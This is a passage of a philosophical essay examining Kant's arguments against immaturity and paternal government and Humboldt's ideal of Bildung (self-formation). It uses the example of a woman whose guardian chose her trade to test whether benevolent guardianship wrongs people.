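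A better defence is that Kant calls immaturity self-incurred *if* its cause is a lack of courage, which leaves room for immaturity with other causes. In the *Anthropology* of 1798, for example, he treats women's legal immaturity as something that society's laws impose on them. He could say the same of anyone whose guardians have never let them try to think for themselves. But the accusation then covers far fewer people than the "large proportion of men" with whom he began.

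Kant may also have meant the charge as a provocation. *Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom* argues that he deliberately joined "self-incurred" to "immaturity" so that readers would have to use their own understanding to solve the puzzle, and then introduced the guardians' part in spreading fear. Telling people that overcoming their immaturity depends partly on them is also useful, even if they did not cause it. A man whose leg has wasted in plaster is not to blame for the weakness, but he still has to do the exercises. Kant's motto makes good sense as advice of this kind, though it doesn't justify the word "guilt".

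So Hamann seems to be right about people who never had a chance to leave their immaturity, and Kant about people who could leave it but don't. The dispute matters less to the case against a benevolent guardian than one might expect, because the cycle is the same whoever is to blame. Hamann's complaint is also narrower than Kant's. He blames the guardian for being blind and for relying on soldiers, so he would need another objection to a guardian who could see and whom people obeyed gladly.

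Hamann may have had the beginnings of one. First Things' *Hamann, Kant, Enlightenment* reports that he thought it a political obligation to unite the natures of guardian and dependent in one person. His reasons were Christian, and he thought maturity included recognising that one depends on God. Still, a person who is both guardian and dependent is close to Aristotle's citizen, who rules and is ruled.

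### The book, the pastor and the doctor

Kant's example of immaturity is someone who relies on a book for his understanding, a pastor for his conscience and a doctor for his diet, and who says, "I need not think, so long as I can pay." One objection is that paying for expertise is sensible. Nobody has time to learn medicine, law and engineering, and a patient who overrules his doctor on his own judgment is likely to harm his health. Proops agrees that Kant goes too far if he means that such reliance is always improper.

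Elsewhere Kant accepts a good deal of reliance on others. In an essay of 1786 he says that letters reporting a great man's death can give us knowledge, once the local authorities have announced the burial and the will. Proops follows Axel Gelfert's suggestion that Kant lets us take other people's word on empirical matters, but not where understanding alone can find the answer, as Kant thinks it can in morals. Proops extends this restriction to metaphysics, since Kant criticises people who believe in an immortal soul merely because Plato did.

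This division fits the pastor best. He can tell a parishioner what the church teaches about a debt, but he can't take over the responsibility for paying it. Kant says in the *Anthropology* that a clergyman neither will nor can answer for what another person does. The division also fits the book, if Kant has in mind a reader who repeats the textbook views of the day without asking what supports them. It doesn't fit the doctor, because which foods harm a weak stomach is an empirical question.

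Schulting instead draws the line at who holds final authority over a judgement and responsibility for it. Suppose two patients follow the same diet on the same doctor's advice. One has asked why, pays attention to whether it helps, and would go to another doctor if it didn't. The other no longer regards what he eats as his business. An outsider might see no difference between them until the doctor makes a mistake, but the first has used the doctor's knowledge to form his own judgement, while the second has replaced his own judgement with the doctor's.

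Kant's remarks on formulas support this distinction. In his logic lectures he says that mechanical rules help the understanding a great deal if one has first thought them through. He also tells people to think from the standpoint of others, as a check on their own prejudices, and he doesn't regard this as immaturity. Listening to many people who disagree and deciding how much weight each deserves takes judgement, which doing what one of them says doesn't require.

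The criterion has a weakness, because people can rarely judge an expert's reasons and often have to judge the expert by training, record or reputation. Being told to "keep the final authority" doesn't help them do this well. Schulting applies the criterion to the Covid pandemic and complains that officials and journalists disparaged people who questioned the virologists. But someone can keep full authority over his own judgement and still judge badly, so although the criterion separates mature people from immature ones, we can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

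It does explain what goes wrong if the woman at the cabinetmaker's hires an adviser and does whatever he says. She is then in the position of Kant's paying customer. Each piece of advice may be worth taking, but she no longer judges anything for herself, including whether he is still worth his fee. A patient who consults a doctor about her diet and runs the rest of her life does not have this problem, so whether reliance on experts amounts to immaturity depends partly on how much of a person's life it covers. A guardian also differs from a hired expert in that the ward usually cannot dismiss him.

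### Why a public has a better chance

Kant thinks that few individuals escape immaturity by their own efforts, but that a public will almost inevitably enlighten itself if it has freedom. These claims seem to conflict, since a public is made up of those same individuals. Kant reasons that a few people, even among the guardians, will always think for themselves, and that they will spread a respect for each person's worth and for everyone's duty to think.

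Proops finds that other people help in two ways. A few bold people can give the rest courage by their example, which matters if fear is a large part of the problem. Other people also correct our mistakes. Kant says in his logic lectures that we tend to find our own ideas faultless, so we need to publish them and let others find the faults.

Enlightenment by example risks becoming another form of guardianship. If most people start thinking independently because a few respected people recommend it, they are still following those people, as Hamann's joke about "our Plato" suggests. Kant's best answer is that leaders can remove obstacles and show that independent thinking is possible without telling anyone what to conclude. Similarly, a child who sees another child walk hasn't learned how to walk, but has less reason to believe warnings that it is dangerous.

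He also warns that guardians can be trapped by the prejudices they plant in the public. Some of them may later stir up that public to force all the guardians back under the yoke, including those who have begun to think for themselves. For similar reasons, he expects little from revolutions. They can end a despot's oppression, but new prejudices will then serve as leading-strings for people who still don't think. The public can change only slowly, because its members have to learn to think for themselves, and nobody can give them that ability overnight.

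### "Argue as much as you like... but obey"

Kant asks for less freedom than his opening suggests. He wants people to be free to make *public* use of their reason, which means writing as a scholar for the whole reading public. Governments may tightly restrict *private* use, which is the use someone makes of reason in a particular post or office. This reverses the ordinary sense of the words, since an official uses his reason privately when he works at his desk and publicly when he writes for a journal at home.

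Schmidt explains the terms through the law. Jurists thought of the private sphere as the sphere of contracts, and Kant's officials have in effect contracted to use their talents for somebody else's purposes. An officer on duty must carry out his orders, but afterwards he may publish criticisms of the army's mistakes. A citizen must pay his taxes but may argue in print that they are unjust. A clergyman must teach his congregation the doctrines of his church, because it employed him on that condition, but he may tell the reading public what he thinks is wrong with those doctrines. If he found anything in them that contradicted the essence of religion, he would have to resign.

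Prussia already worked more or less like this. Schmidt describes cases from 1776 and 1783 in which Baron von Zedlitz, who supervised the churches for Frederick, ruled that clergymen could publish what they liked if they kept their scholarly opinions separate from their parish duties. Kant had reviewed a book by the clergyman in the second case. Kant's theory was partly a justification of existing policy.

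A clergyman may not be able to keep the two roles apart, because a congregation that has read his criticisms will hear his sermon differently. Kant replies that the preacher only reports the church's teachings and arguments and draws practical lessons from them. According to First Things, Hamann thought that the public and the private could not be separated at all, and that any attempt to approach the ideal of separating them would be despotic.

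Kant says that only a ruler with a large and disciplined army, like Frederick, can tell his subjects to argue but obey, and that a republic would not dare. On Proops's reconstruction, Kant thinks a weaker state would have to ban religious quarrels because it could not stop them from turning into riots. Kant concludes that less civil freedom can leave more room for freedom of mind. Many democracies have since let their citizens both argue about religion and choose their governments, so the trade-off is less general than Kant supposed.

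On this view, a strong ruler can stay in place while his subjects become enlightened. But Kant expects free thinking to grow inside the "hard shell" of obedience, gradually make people more able to *act* freely, and eventually influence the principles of government. He does not say when this will happen or how subjects could hurry a ruler who was slow to change.

Public argument may also give people too little exercise in judgement. Writing for the public trains them to find reasons and meet objections, which is a large part of judgement, but it doesn't give them practice in deciding something and living with the result. Kant's child learned to walk by falling, but a subject who may argue about every law and must obey all of them can't learn from his own decisions in the same way. It isn't clear that he would be ready to govern himself when he was finally allowed to. Only people who could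 read, write and get into print could take full part in public reason. Others might benefit from the debate, but they got less practice in judgement.

Another weakness appeared within a few years, because the freedom to argue depended on Frederick and did not long outlast him. In 1794 Kant himself promised Frederick's successor that he would stay silent, "as Your Majesty's most loyal subject". Schmidt recounts in his later essay that Kant published the letter in 1798, after that king's death, and explained that he had chosen the phrase so that his promise would lapse when the king died.

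### The contract that nobody can make

Kant sets one limit that even a popular and tolerant ruler may not cross. He asks whether a synod of clergymen could bind itself by oath to an unalterable set of doctrines, and so secure a permanent guardianship over its members and through them over the people. He replies that such a contract would be "absolutely null and void", even if the supreme power and the most solemn peace treaties confirmed it.

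1. A measure can be a law for a people only if the people could impose it on itself.
2. The original destiny of human nature is to progress in enlightenment, which includes extending and correcting what people know.
3. A creed that nobody may ever question would prevent this progress.
4. A people therefore could not impose such a creed on itself.
5. A monarch has his authority to make laws only because he unites the people's will in his own, so he may not impose on them what they could not impose on themselves.

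Conclusion: permanent guardianship over belief is void, whether the clergy, the people or the king agrees to it.

The first step is a test for laws that doesn't involve a vote. Schmidt regards it as a forerunner of Kant's later view that the social contract is an idea for testing laws rather than a past event. People have often sworn to creeds like this, so "could" must mean more than being able to sign one. It must mean something like "could without contradicting what gives them the authority to make laws".

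There are two ways to find the contradiction. Kant emphasises human destiny, which brings in something close to the value premise, so a reader who doubts that human beings have a destiny can reject the second step. The other way assumes less. A people that makes a law is using its judgement about what laws to have. If it gives up for ever the right to question a law, it uses that judgement to forbid its later use, including the use it would need to notice that the law was a mistake. This version is a weaker objection to a creed that contained no mistakes, whereas on Kant's version people would still lose the chance to make progress themselves.

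Kant also argues that one generation may not put the next in a position where it cannot correct its knowledge. This is easier to accept, since the next generation never agreed to the arrangement. It would be enough to rule out a permanent creed, but not a guardianship that each generation adopted for itself. Kant rules out such a guardianship separately, by saying that people may not agree to an unquestionable religious constitution even for a single lifetime. A man may postpone his own enlightenment for a limited time, but if he renounces it altogether, even just for himself, he violates "the sacred rights of mankind".

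This goes further than the argument from right requires. The woman at the cabinetmaker's can complain that she never agreed to her placement. Someone who has agreed to permanent guardianship over her beliefs has no such complaint, yet Kant holds that her agreement does not count, because she cannot give away her right to think. Critics may find this a little paternal, since it overrides what she wants in the name of her dignity. Kant can answer that he leaves her decisions to her and denies only that anyone can hold her to the promise if she changes her mind.

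Kant's test rules out arrangements that people may not question or revise, so it allows more than it may seem to. A people could accept a fixed order for a short time while waiting for a better one, if every citizen may publish criticisms of it and people can bring proposed changes to the crown once enough of them agree. Aristotle's citizens, who gladly obey a godlike king for life, would not obviously fail the test if they could keep discussing whether he deserved their obedience.

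Kant also writes mainly about religion, because he considers immaturity there the most harmful and dishonourable kind, and because rulers have no interest in acting as guardians over the arts and sciences. He tells the monarch to keep out of his subjects' salvation, but doesn't say the same about their housing, diet or work. Under the rules of 1784, the woman at the cabinetmaker's could publish a pamphlet against her placement, but she would still have to go to the workshop.

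## Kant in 1793: why a fatherly government wrongs its subjects

By 1793 Kant had an objection to sending the woman to the workshop at all. He argued in *Theory and Practice* (1793) that nobody may force others to be happy in the way he thinks best for them. The argument is in a section headed "Against Hobbes". The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) had held that a sovereign has no contractual obligations to his people and can do no injustice to a citizen.

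Kant imagines a government founded on benevolence, like a father's towards his children. It treats its subjects as too immature to tell what is truly useful or harmful to them. They have to wait passively for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy, and they depend on his kindness for him to want their happiness at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it suspends all the subjects' freedom and leaves them without any rights.

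*Despotism*, an entry in a lexicon of Kant's terms, suggests that the word's root meaning for him is law and force without freedom. He didn't use it as a measure of cruelty, so calling fatherly rule the greatest despotism doesn't imply that a ruler who fusses over people is worse than one who tortures them. He may have called it the greatest because it reaches so far. A greedy tyrant wants his subjects' money and may not care what trade they follow or how they spend their evenings, but a ruler who has taken charge of their happiness has a reason to care about all of it.

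The passage falls under freedom, one of three principles on which Kant thinks a rightful state must rest. Freedom belongs to every member of the state as a human being. Equality belongs to everyone as a subject. It means that each person can use the law against anyone except the head of state, and that no inherited privilege may block a talented person's rise. Independence belongs only to citizens, who share in making the laws. A citizen must be an adult man who supports himself by selling what is his rather than hiring himself out. A wig-maker therefore qualifies and a barber does not, though Kant admits that the line is hard to draw.

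Kant's *Doctrine of Right* of 1797, translated as *Science of Right*, excludes apprentices and all women from active citizenship, so the woman at the cabinetmaker's could not vote. But she still has freedom as a human being, so she can object when the state chooses her trade.

### The argument from right

Kant's reasoning has four premises.

1. Everyone has a right to seek happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others the same freedom under a general law.
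2. The state may use force only to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's.
3. Happiness supplies no general law for this purpose, because people disagree about what it is and nobody can prescribe to others how to attain it.
4. A paternal government forces its subjects to be happy in the way the ruler thinks best.

Conclusion: a paternal government wrongs its subjects by taking away freedom that is theirs by right, however kind the ruler is.

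Kant later called freedom the only innate right, and defined it as independence from constraint by another's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains why the state can use force without violating this right. If I block your door and the police remove me, they have hindered a hindrance to freedom, and I lose only a freedom I had no right to. The woman's guardian can't use this defense, because her inn would not have hindered anyone's freedom.

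The premise about happiness is weak if its only support is that people disagree. Disagreement is a reason not to make one law telling everyone how to be happy, but the woman's guardian studied her in particular and might recommend something quite different for her brother. Kant has a deeper reason, which the Stanford entry also sets out. Even if all human beings wanted the same thing, that would be a contingent fact, and he refuses to base a principle of right on contingent facts. Right concerns whether people's choices can coexist, not what they choose. This reason applies even to a placement chosen to suit one person, but it will convince only someone who already accepts that freedom, rather than welfare, settles what the state may force people to do.

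Guyer (2024), in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, traces this priority to Kant's moral philosophy as a whole, in which the fundamental value is people's freedom to set their own ends. Right is the part of morality that the state may enforce. Other scholars think Kant's doctrine of right is independent of his ethics, in which case someone could accept it without sharing Kant's view of what is most valuable. Even on Guyer's reading, the duty to develop our abilities belongs to a different part of morality, outside right.

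Under Kant's argument, the state may still provide material benefits. He allows measures that make people richer, such as restrictions on imports, if they keep the commonwealth strong enough to survive. In 1797 he also lets the state tax people with property to support the poor and to raise abandoned children. Such taxes force the rich to help keep others alive, but they don't impose a view of happiness on anyone. Wolff would have supported many of the same measures, but he made happiness the state's purpose. In practice the difference could be small, because Kant leaves it to the head of state to judge what the commonwealth's strength requires. A ruler could order a healthier diet to strengthen his army, without appealing to his subjects' happiness.

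### A kind ruler who makes no mistakes

None of these premises is about people losing their ability to judge, and none assumes that the ruler is mistaken about what would make them happy.

In *The Contest of Faculties* (1798), Kant asks why no ruler has dared to say openly that his people have no rights against him and owe their happiness to his beneficence. He answers that saying so would make all his subjects rise up, even if they had lived like docile sheep, well fed, well protected and led by a kind and understanding master. Free beings cannot be content with comforts that others provide, because they also care about the principle on which they receive them.

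As a prediction, this is doubtful. Kant himself wrote in 1784 that people grow fond of their immaturity, and near the end of *Theory and Practice* he observes that people become content with what they have under any constitution that lasts long enough. Subjects might therefore not object to the ruler's announcement. But the argument from right doesn't depend on their reaction, since a ruler can wrong people who don't object.

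Kant does rely on the ruler's mistakes when he defends "freedom of the pen". He says that subjects should assume their ruler means well, so any injustice must come from error or ignorance, and they must be able to tell him about it. To suppose that he could never err would be to treat him as more than human. This defence would not apply to a ruler who made no mistakes. Kant's other defence still would, because it rests on each person's need to be convinced by reason that the state's coercion is lawful.

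### Paternal and patriotic government

Kant's alternative to paternal government in 1793 is patriotic government, in which the country is the parent and the ruler is one of its children. Everyone, including the head of state, regards the commonwealth as a mother's womb, or the land as a father's ground, which they must leave to their descendants.

In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant adds that a patriotic government may treat its subjects as members of a family, as long as it also treats them as citizens, under laws that recognise their independence. He says this while discussing the separation of powers, where he argues that the executive issues decrees, which settle particular cases, and becomes despotic if it also makes the laws. Kant doesn't connect this with fatherly care, but a good father attends to what each child needs. A guardian who picks the right trade for each person has to do it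 by decree, since no general law could specify that this woman should make cabinets.

In his *Anthropology* of 1798, Kant links paternal government to the immaturity he had described in 1784. He writes ironically that heads of state call themselves fathers of the country because they know better than their subjects how to make them happy, and that they condemn the people to permanent immaturity for their own good. In the same tone, he says that Adam Smith was wrong to call such rulers the greatest spendthrifts of all, and offers as proof the "wise" laws against luxury in many countries. The irony is sharper because a spendthrift adult could be given a guardian, in Erfurt for example, yet rulers who wasted their countries' money were acting as guardians over their subjects' spending.

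### A guardian who only advises

Suppose the guardian had told the woman that cabinetmaking would suit her and left the decision to her. Like the adviser she might have hired, he would take no choice from her, so she would have no complaint under Kant's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with two kinds of generosity. Improving another person's property without permission wrongs him because it takes over his choice, but paying money into a fund for him to use as he likes does not wrong him.

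An adviser could frighten the woman about innkeeping, or mention only the trades he favours, without crossing this boundary. In the introduction to the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that innate freedom permits telling people untruths, because they are free not to believe them. He makes an exception for lies that directly infringe someone's rights, and he condemns lying in his ethics, but an adviser who merely misled the woman would not have violated her right. An adviser whom everybody believed could therefore direct most people's lives without wronging them in Kant's sense. Anyone who finds this disturbing has to rely on the capacity argument, or extend the argument from right to cover manipulation as well as force.

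### A guardian whom people have asked to rule

In 1784 Kant had already declared void any contract that put people's beliefs under permanent guardianship, and in 1793 he extends this to rights in general. He argues that nobody can agree to have only duties and no rights, because the contract would take away his right to make contracts and so invalidate itself. Kant concludes this too quickly, since a person can use his power to make contracts one last time, just as he can spend his last coin.

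*Science of Right* gives a better version of the argument. Someone who submitted to total dependence would cease to be a person in law, and only a person can make a contract. The master might still be obeyed, but the dependent could no longer owe him obedience. People can, however, contract for work of a definite kind and amount. By analogy, the woman could ask a guardian to choose her trade, as long as she did not also give him control over the rest of her life.

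When a people asks for a guardian, some of its members will presumably have voted against him. Kant accepts majority votes on laws, but a majority cannot vote away the freedom that each person has as a human being. His test of a just law is whether a whole people *could* agree to it. If they could, subjects must regard the law as just, even if they would refuse it today. For example, they can't call a war tax unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, since the war may be unavoidable. An older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this test disregards people's actual wishes and allows for reasons that only the state knows.

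A guardian could exploit this by saying that everyone would agree to his arrangements if they knew what he knows. Kant has to reply that people can't give up the right to decide for themselves even if they wish to, so no information could make such an agreement possible. This rules out a general guardianship, but it less clearly rules out a single restriction, such as a ban on a dangerous medicine, which a sensible people might well impose on itself.

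### An autocrat who governs in a republican spirit

In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant distinguishes who holds supreme power from how they govern. A republican government separates making laws from carrying them out. A monarch can at least govern in the spirit of such a system, and Kant mentions that Frederick II called himself merely the highest servant of the state. In *The Contest of Faculties*, he says a monarch has a duty to treat the people according to laws that a people of mature reason would give itself, although the monarch doesn't literally ask for their consent.

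This autocrat would let the woman keep her inn. The argument against paternal government is therefore not an argument against rule by one person. A very able ruler could decide alone about taxes, courts and roads and still leave people to seek happiness in their own way.

Kant also objects to the saying that autocracy is the best constitution if the monarch is good, meaning that he has both the judgement and the will to do right. In the *Doctrine of Right* he dismisses this as a tautology, that the best constitution is the best. The saying is useless as advice on designing a constitution, because it gives no method for finding such a monarch. But someone who supposes that we already have one is making a real claim, that we would be better off under him, and the charge of tautology doesn't refute it. To refute it Kant needs his further point, that people who only obey are not citizens. He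 had explained in 1793 why this matters: people cannot do themselves an injustice, but someone who decides for others can do them one, so only the united will of the people may make the law.

For this reason Kant allows autocracy only as a provisional state. *Science of Right* bases this on the original contract, his idea of a people's agreement to form a state. The spirit of that contract obliges the ruler to change how he governs, gradually if necessary and with no set deadline, until it matches a pure republic, where the law itself is sovereign and does not depend on a particular person.

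In *The Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Essay "What Is Enlightenment?"*, Taylor reads the "hard shell" of the 1784 essay as temporary protection of this kind, which the subjects eventually outgrow, and suggests that self-interest may lead the monarch to accept this. On this reading, the autocrat is excused for the time being because his subjects cannot yet govern themselves, so their abilities matter after all. But his duty to reform comes from the idea of the contract, and would presumably remain even if their judgement never improved.

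### A wrong without a remedy

Kant denies that subjects may overthrow a paternal government, even if the head of state has broken the original contract and governs tyrannically. If the ruler and the people disagreed about whether he had broken it, someone would have to judge between them, and that judge would be the real head of state. Kant also thinks that a general practice of resistance would destroy every lawful constitution, and with it the only condition in which people can have rights. He blames the pursuit of happiness for both despotism and rebellion, because the sovereign becomes a despot by trying to make people happy as he thinks best, and they rebel because they want to be happy in their own way.

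Kant holds that the ruler still does wrong, and he finds Hobbes's general claim that a ruler cannot wrong his subjects "quite terrifying". He says the claim would be correct only if "injustice" meant an injury that entitles the victim to use force. Subjects keep their rights against the head of state and may publish their complaints, but they may not enforce those rights. The *Doctrine of Right* adds that their representatives in parliament may refuse some of the government's demands, and that any subject may emigrate, taking his movable goods and the money from the sale of his land.

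This is awkward for Kant because, as Guyer stresses, he normally counts something as a matter of right only if it may be secured by force. A court could stop a neighbour who tried to keep the woman in the workshop, but she has only a claim against the head of state that he ought to respect. A well-meaning ruler can learn from Kant's argument what he must not do, but under that argument nobody may stop him if he does it anyway. If he also bans criticism, his subjects lose what Kant calls the only safeguard of their rights.

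A follower of Kant might try to justify resistance in extreme cases. The lexicon entry *Despotism* notes that he distinguished despotism from barbarism, which is force without freedom or law. Under barbarism there is no lawful constitution for rebels to destroy, so his main reason against rebellion would not apply. But a paternal government that keeps orderly laws is not barbarism, so its subjects could not use this argument.

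## Bildung: what self-formation means and where the idea came from

Under Kant's argument from right, the woman at the cabinetmaker's could have kept her inn even if running it would have taught her nothing. Humboldt cares most about what she would have become by running it. He calls this self-formation Bildung. It is his version of the growth that, according to the capacity argument's value premise, is a main part of the human good.

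### From the image of God to Mendelssohn and Herder

*Bildung* comes from *Bild*, meaning "image". Medieval German mystics such as Meister Eckhart wrote of the soul taking on the image of God, and later Protestant writers on the inner life continued to use this language. In the religious use, God supplies the pattern, and the soul does best by giving up its own will and letting him shape it. Humboldt kept the idea of being formed, but he thought people form themselves through their own activity, and that the result differs for each person.

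In between, the word became a term for civilisation. In *Ueber die Frage*, his answer to Zöllner's question, published in September 1784, Mendelssohn wrote that the words enlightenment, culture and Bildung were new to German and belonged only to the language of books. He made Bildung the broadest of the three and divided it into culture, the practical side, seen in crafts, arts and manners, and enlightenment, the theoretical side, made up of rational knowledge and reflection. He called all three modifications of social life, so a whole people could have more or less of them. Kant's essay in the December number was not a reply to Mendelssohn, because Kant had not yet received the September issue when he wrote it. Mendelssohn also distinguished what people need as human beings from what they need as citizens, a distinction Humboldt would take up, and warned that the two could conflict.

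The philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder brought the idea closer to self-formation. In *Reflections on the Philosophy of the History of Mankind* (1784–91), he held that humanity is the purpose of human nature and that God had put people's fate into their own hands. God still sets the goal, but people have to reach it themselves.

### Humboldt's formula

According to the *Editor's Introduction* (1969) to the Cambridge edition, parts of Humboldt's book on the limits of the state appeared early, despite the censors, in Friedrich Schiller's journal *Neue Thalia* and in the *Berlinische Monatsschrift*, which had printed Mendelssohn's and Kant's essays.

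In "Of the Individual Man", the second chapter of *The Limits of State Action*, Humboldt defines the true end of man as the "highest and most harmonious development of his powers to a complete and consistent whole". "Development" translates *Bildung*, and the German word behind "harmonious" means "proportionate". People's powers should therefore grow as far as possible, but none at the expense of the whole. Humboldt adds that reason, not passing inclination, prescribes this end, so someone content with a narrow life can be mistaken about what is good for her.

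Bildung requires freedom and a variety of situations. Even the freest person develops less in a monotonous position. Van Belkom (2017), in *Bildung and the Limits of the State*, finds an unstated premise in this claim, that similar situations favour some traits over others and so do not develop a person's powers in proportion. An innkeeper who has to calm a drunk, bargain with a brewer and nurse a sick traveller uses more of her abilities than one who only pours beer.

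Humboldt regards the two conditions as almost one, because variety always follows from freedom and because one kind of oppression leaves people alone but imposes a shape on everything around them. This gives him an objection that Kant's argument from right lacks. Suppose a guardian lets the woman make every choice but arranges her surroundings so that she only meets the same few options. He has taken away one of the conditions of her Bildung without forcing her to do anything. He could try to compensate by planning varied difficulties for her, but he would still determine their shape. At the end of the chapter, Humboldt wants even physical nature to receive only the shape that individuals choose to give it, within the limits of their powers and rights.

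Variety can also shrink without a guardian. Humboldt thinks each age has less of it than the one before, because people have cleared the great forests and drained the marshes, and because growing contact makes them more alike. With better tools and more knowledge, they less often have to invent something or decide in a hurry. He grants that a richer intellectual and moral variety has replaced the physical kind, but he isn't sure people can develop the finer powers without first going through the rougher struggles. If he is right to worry, comfort, whoever provides it, removes some of the occasions for people to use their powers.

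Humboldt's theory contains a circle, because freedom is a condition of Bildung, but his first chapter also says that a higher degree of freedom requires an equally high degree of Bildung. He can answer that the two grow together by steps, since he thinks individuality arises from freedom and variety and then produces more of both. But a guardian could always reply that his wards have not yet reached the next step. Humboldt places the burden on the guardian, arguing that if the people of his age are as cultivated as they boast of being, they have a claim to the freedom that goes with it.

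### One power at a time

Humboldt argues that people can avoid becoming one-sided, even though they can act with only one power at a time and weaken it if they spread it over many objects. He says they can combine their powers instead of multiplying the things they work on, and can draw at each stage of life on abilities that are fading and on others that are only beginning to show. A cabinetmaker who used to draw for pleasure can use her eye for line to shape the back of a chair, without taking up painting as a second career.

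Humboldt thinks each person can achieve at most one of the perfections of which human character is capable, but people can gain much of what they lack from one another through close relationships such as marriage. This works only if they are intimate enough to understand each other and independent enough to turn what they learn into something of their own. They also have to differ enough for each to admire what the other has, but not so much that they can't understand it. By this test, a guardian whose mind was far above his wards' would be a poor companion for them.

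Humboldt held that whatever people receive from outside is only a seed, and that only their own activity can turn even the finest seed into a blessing for them. This is a strong form of the exercise premise. It applies to everything a guardian might give, including good advice, a good education and a well-chosen trade.

Bildung stresses growth from within, but for Humboldt it also requires engagement with the world. In *Theorie der Bildung des Menschen*, an unfinished piece probably written between 1793 and 1795 and first published in 1903, he wants people to link the self to the world through "the most general, vivid, and free reciprocal action", in the translation used in *The Origins of German Self-Cultivation*. People need material to exercise their powers on, so they should take in as much of the world as they can and make it part of themselves without losing themselves in it. The innkeeper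 learns from her guests how to read strangers, and she gradually shapes the inn in a way nobody else would have.

### Two cabinetmakers

Imagine two cabinetmakers whose drawers a customer cannot tell apart. One chose the trade after trying two others, and worked out her own way of cutting joints by trial and error. The other was drilled by a master from childhood in a fixed sequence of cuts until he could make them without thinking. In the third chapter of *Ideen zu einem Versuch, die Grenzen der Wirksamkeit des Staats zu bestimmen*, Humboldt argues that whatever people do not choose for themselves stays foreign to them, and that they do it with mechanical skill and not with truly human power. On this view, the first cabinetmaker's skill is part of who she is, while the second has only acquired a skill.

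Humboldt overstates when he says that unchosen work stays foreign *for ever*. In the same chapter he observes that people can find something for their inner life in situations they did not choose, and that work taken up only for its usefulness often becomes attractive in itself. So the woman whose guardian placed her with a cabinetmaker might make the trade her own, though she would have missed the formation that comes from choosing it. Choice and drill can also go together, as when a violinist decides to practise scales for four hours a day.

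The drilled cabinetmaker may be well schooled, and in modern German *Bildung* often just means education. Van Belkom cites Martin Schulz, who promised in 2017, as leader of Germany's Social Democrats, to make the country number one for Bildung and qualifications. Humboldt thought that a school can provide seeds, but that the circumstances of a whole life affect people more. In chapter VI he places public education entirely outside the limits of what the state should do. He argues that even a state that only appointed and paid the teachers would favour some definite form of character, because anything under a single direction tends to have uniform effects.

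The drilled cabinetmaker may also be happy. Humboldt complains that modern states care about what people have, whereas ancient states cared about what people were. He isn't against happiness, but he thinks that for vigorous people it consists in striving for a goal and reaching it by their own strength, so nobody can give it to them.

Wolff too thought that people should perfect their powers, so he would have wanted more for the man than happiness. But Moggach explains in *Post-Kantian Perfectionism* that Wolff combined Leibniz's view that people act from within with the idea of inertia from Newton's physics. In Wolff's view, people have their own powers, but something outside has to set these in motion and steer them, and without a state people would become inactive. He therefore needs a ruler to supply the push, but Humboldt thought that a push from outside produces people like the second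 cabinetmaker.

Bildung also differs from Kant's autonomy. An autonomous will gives itself the moral law, which is the same for every rational being. Bildung makes people differ from one another, and it includes feeling and imagination as well as the will. Humboldt thinks people are greatest when their feelings are rich in ideas and their ideas rich in feeling. Someone who always did his duty but had let his imagination wither could be fully autonomous and still lack Bildung.

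### Kant, Leibniz or biology

Scholars disagree about where Humboldt found this idea. On Moggach's Kantian reading, freedom itself is to be perfected. This reading fits Humboldt's limits on the state very well, but it fits his starting point less well. Humboldt begins with the true end of man, whereas Moggach says that this kind of perfectionism does not depend on any given end or fixed view of human nature.

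Humboldt had certainly read Kant, having studied the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1788. In his first chapter he cites Kant's moral philosophy on the highest good, the union of virtue with the happiness it deserves, but he disagrees with it. He complains that the man who saw morality in its greatest purity still relied on "a highly artificial machinery" to supply happiness as a reward from outside, instead of as something people win for themselves. In Chapter III he says that people who are often led come to give up what is left of their own activity almost willingly, which is very like the cycle in Kant's essay on enlightenment. But he doesn't cite the essay there or anywhere else in the first six chapters, so the resemblance doesn't establish that he drew on it. He cannot have taken anything from Kant's attack on paternal government, which appeared in 1793, after he had finished.

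The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) is another candidate. He held that each mind is the source of its own changes and follows its own law of development. Humboldt's ideal society sounds similar, because each person in it would develop only out of himself and for his own sake. But Leibniz says that minds have no windows, and they do not really act on one another. God has arranged in advance for their changes to match. Humboldt's people do change one another, and in chapter III he wants their relationships to open passages between them. He doesn't cite Leibniz in these chapters either.

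A third reading draws on biology. Eighteenth-century naturalists argued over whether an embryo exists complete in miniature and only grows, or forms part by part, a process called epigenesis. Fareld, in *Wilhelm von Humboldt’s freedom as epigenetic self-cultivation*, uses the second theory to interpret Humboldt's freedom as a successive and unpredictable self-generation. Humboldt cites Goethe's essay on the metamorphosis of plants and describes each form that a person achieves as the material for a finer one. He also says that plants only repeat the same stages, while in human beings each blossom gives way to a more beautiful one, and the last lies hidden in eternity. This fits epigenesis better than the growth of a miniature, but citing Goethe on plants doesn't show that Humboldt adopted a theory of embryos.

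The readings are partly compatible, but it matters which is nearest the truth. If a self unfolds from a pattern already inside it, a guardian who could read that pattern would know what each person ought to become and might help them become it, as Wolff's ruler was supposed to do. There is no finished pattern to read if a self takes shape only as the person acts. The woman's guardian was right that she had a gift for cabinetmaking, but he could not have found in her the person she would have become through years of innkeeping. Fareld may still overstate the point by calling the process "unpredictable", since a good enough observer might predict even a process that happens step by step. Humboldt would then have to fall back on the argument that the woman must still do the growing herself, however accurately someone predicts the result.

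Fareld also rejects the historian Frederick Beiser's view that the book is a strict theory of laissez-faire. She sees Humboldt's state as both minimal and gigantic, because it does very little directly but has to secure the conditions under which everyone can develop.

### How far back to Aristotle?

Humboldt quotes Aristotle with approval at the end of his comparison of ancient and modern states in chapter I. In the passage, from the end of *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7, Aristotle says that what belongs to each creature by nature is best and most pleasant for it, so the happiest life for a human being is the life according to intellect. But Humboldt did not get his formula from this passage, because Aristotle is praising contemplation, one activity that is best for human beings as such, while Humboldt wants all of a person's powers to develop in proportion and into something individual.

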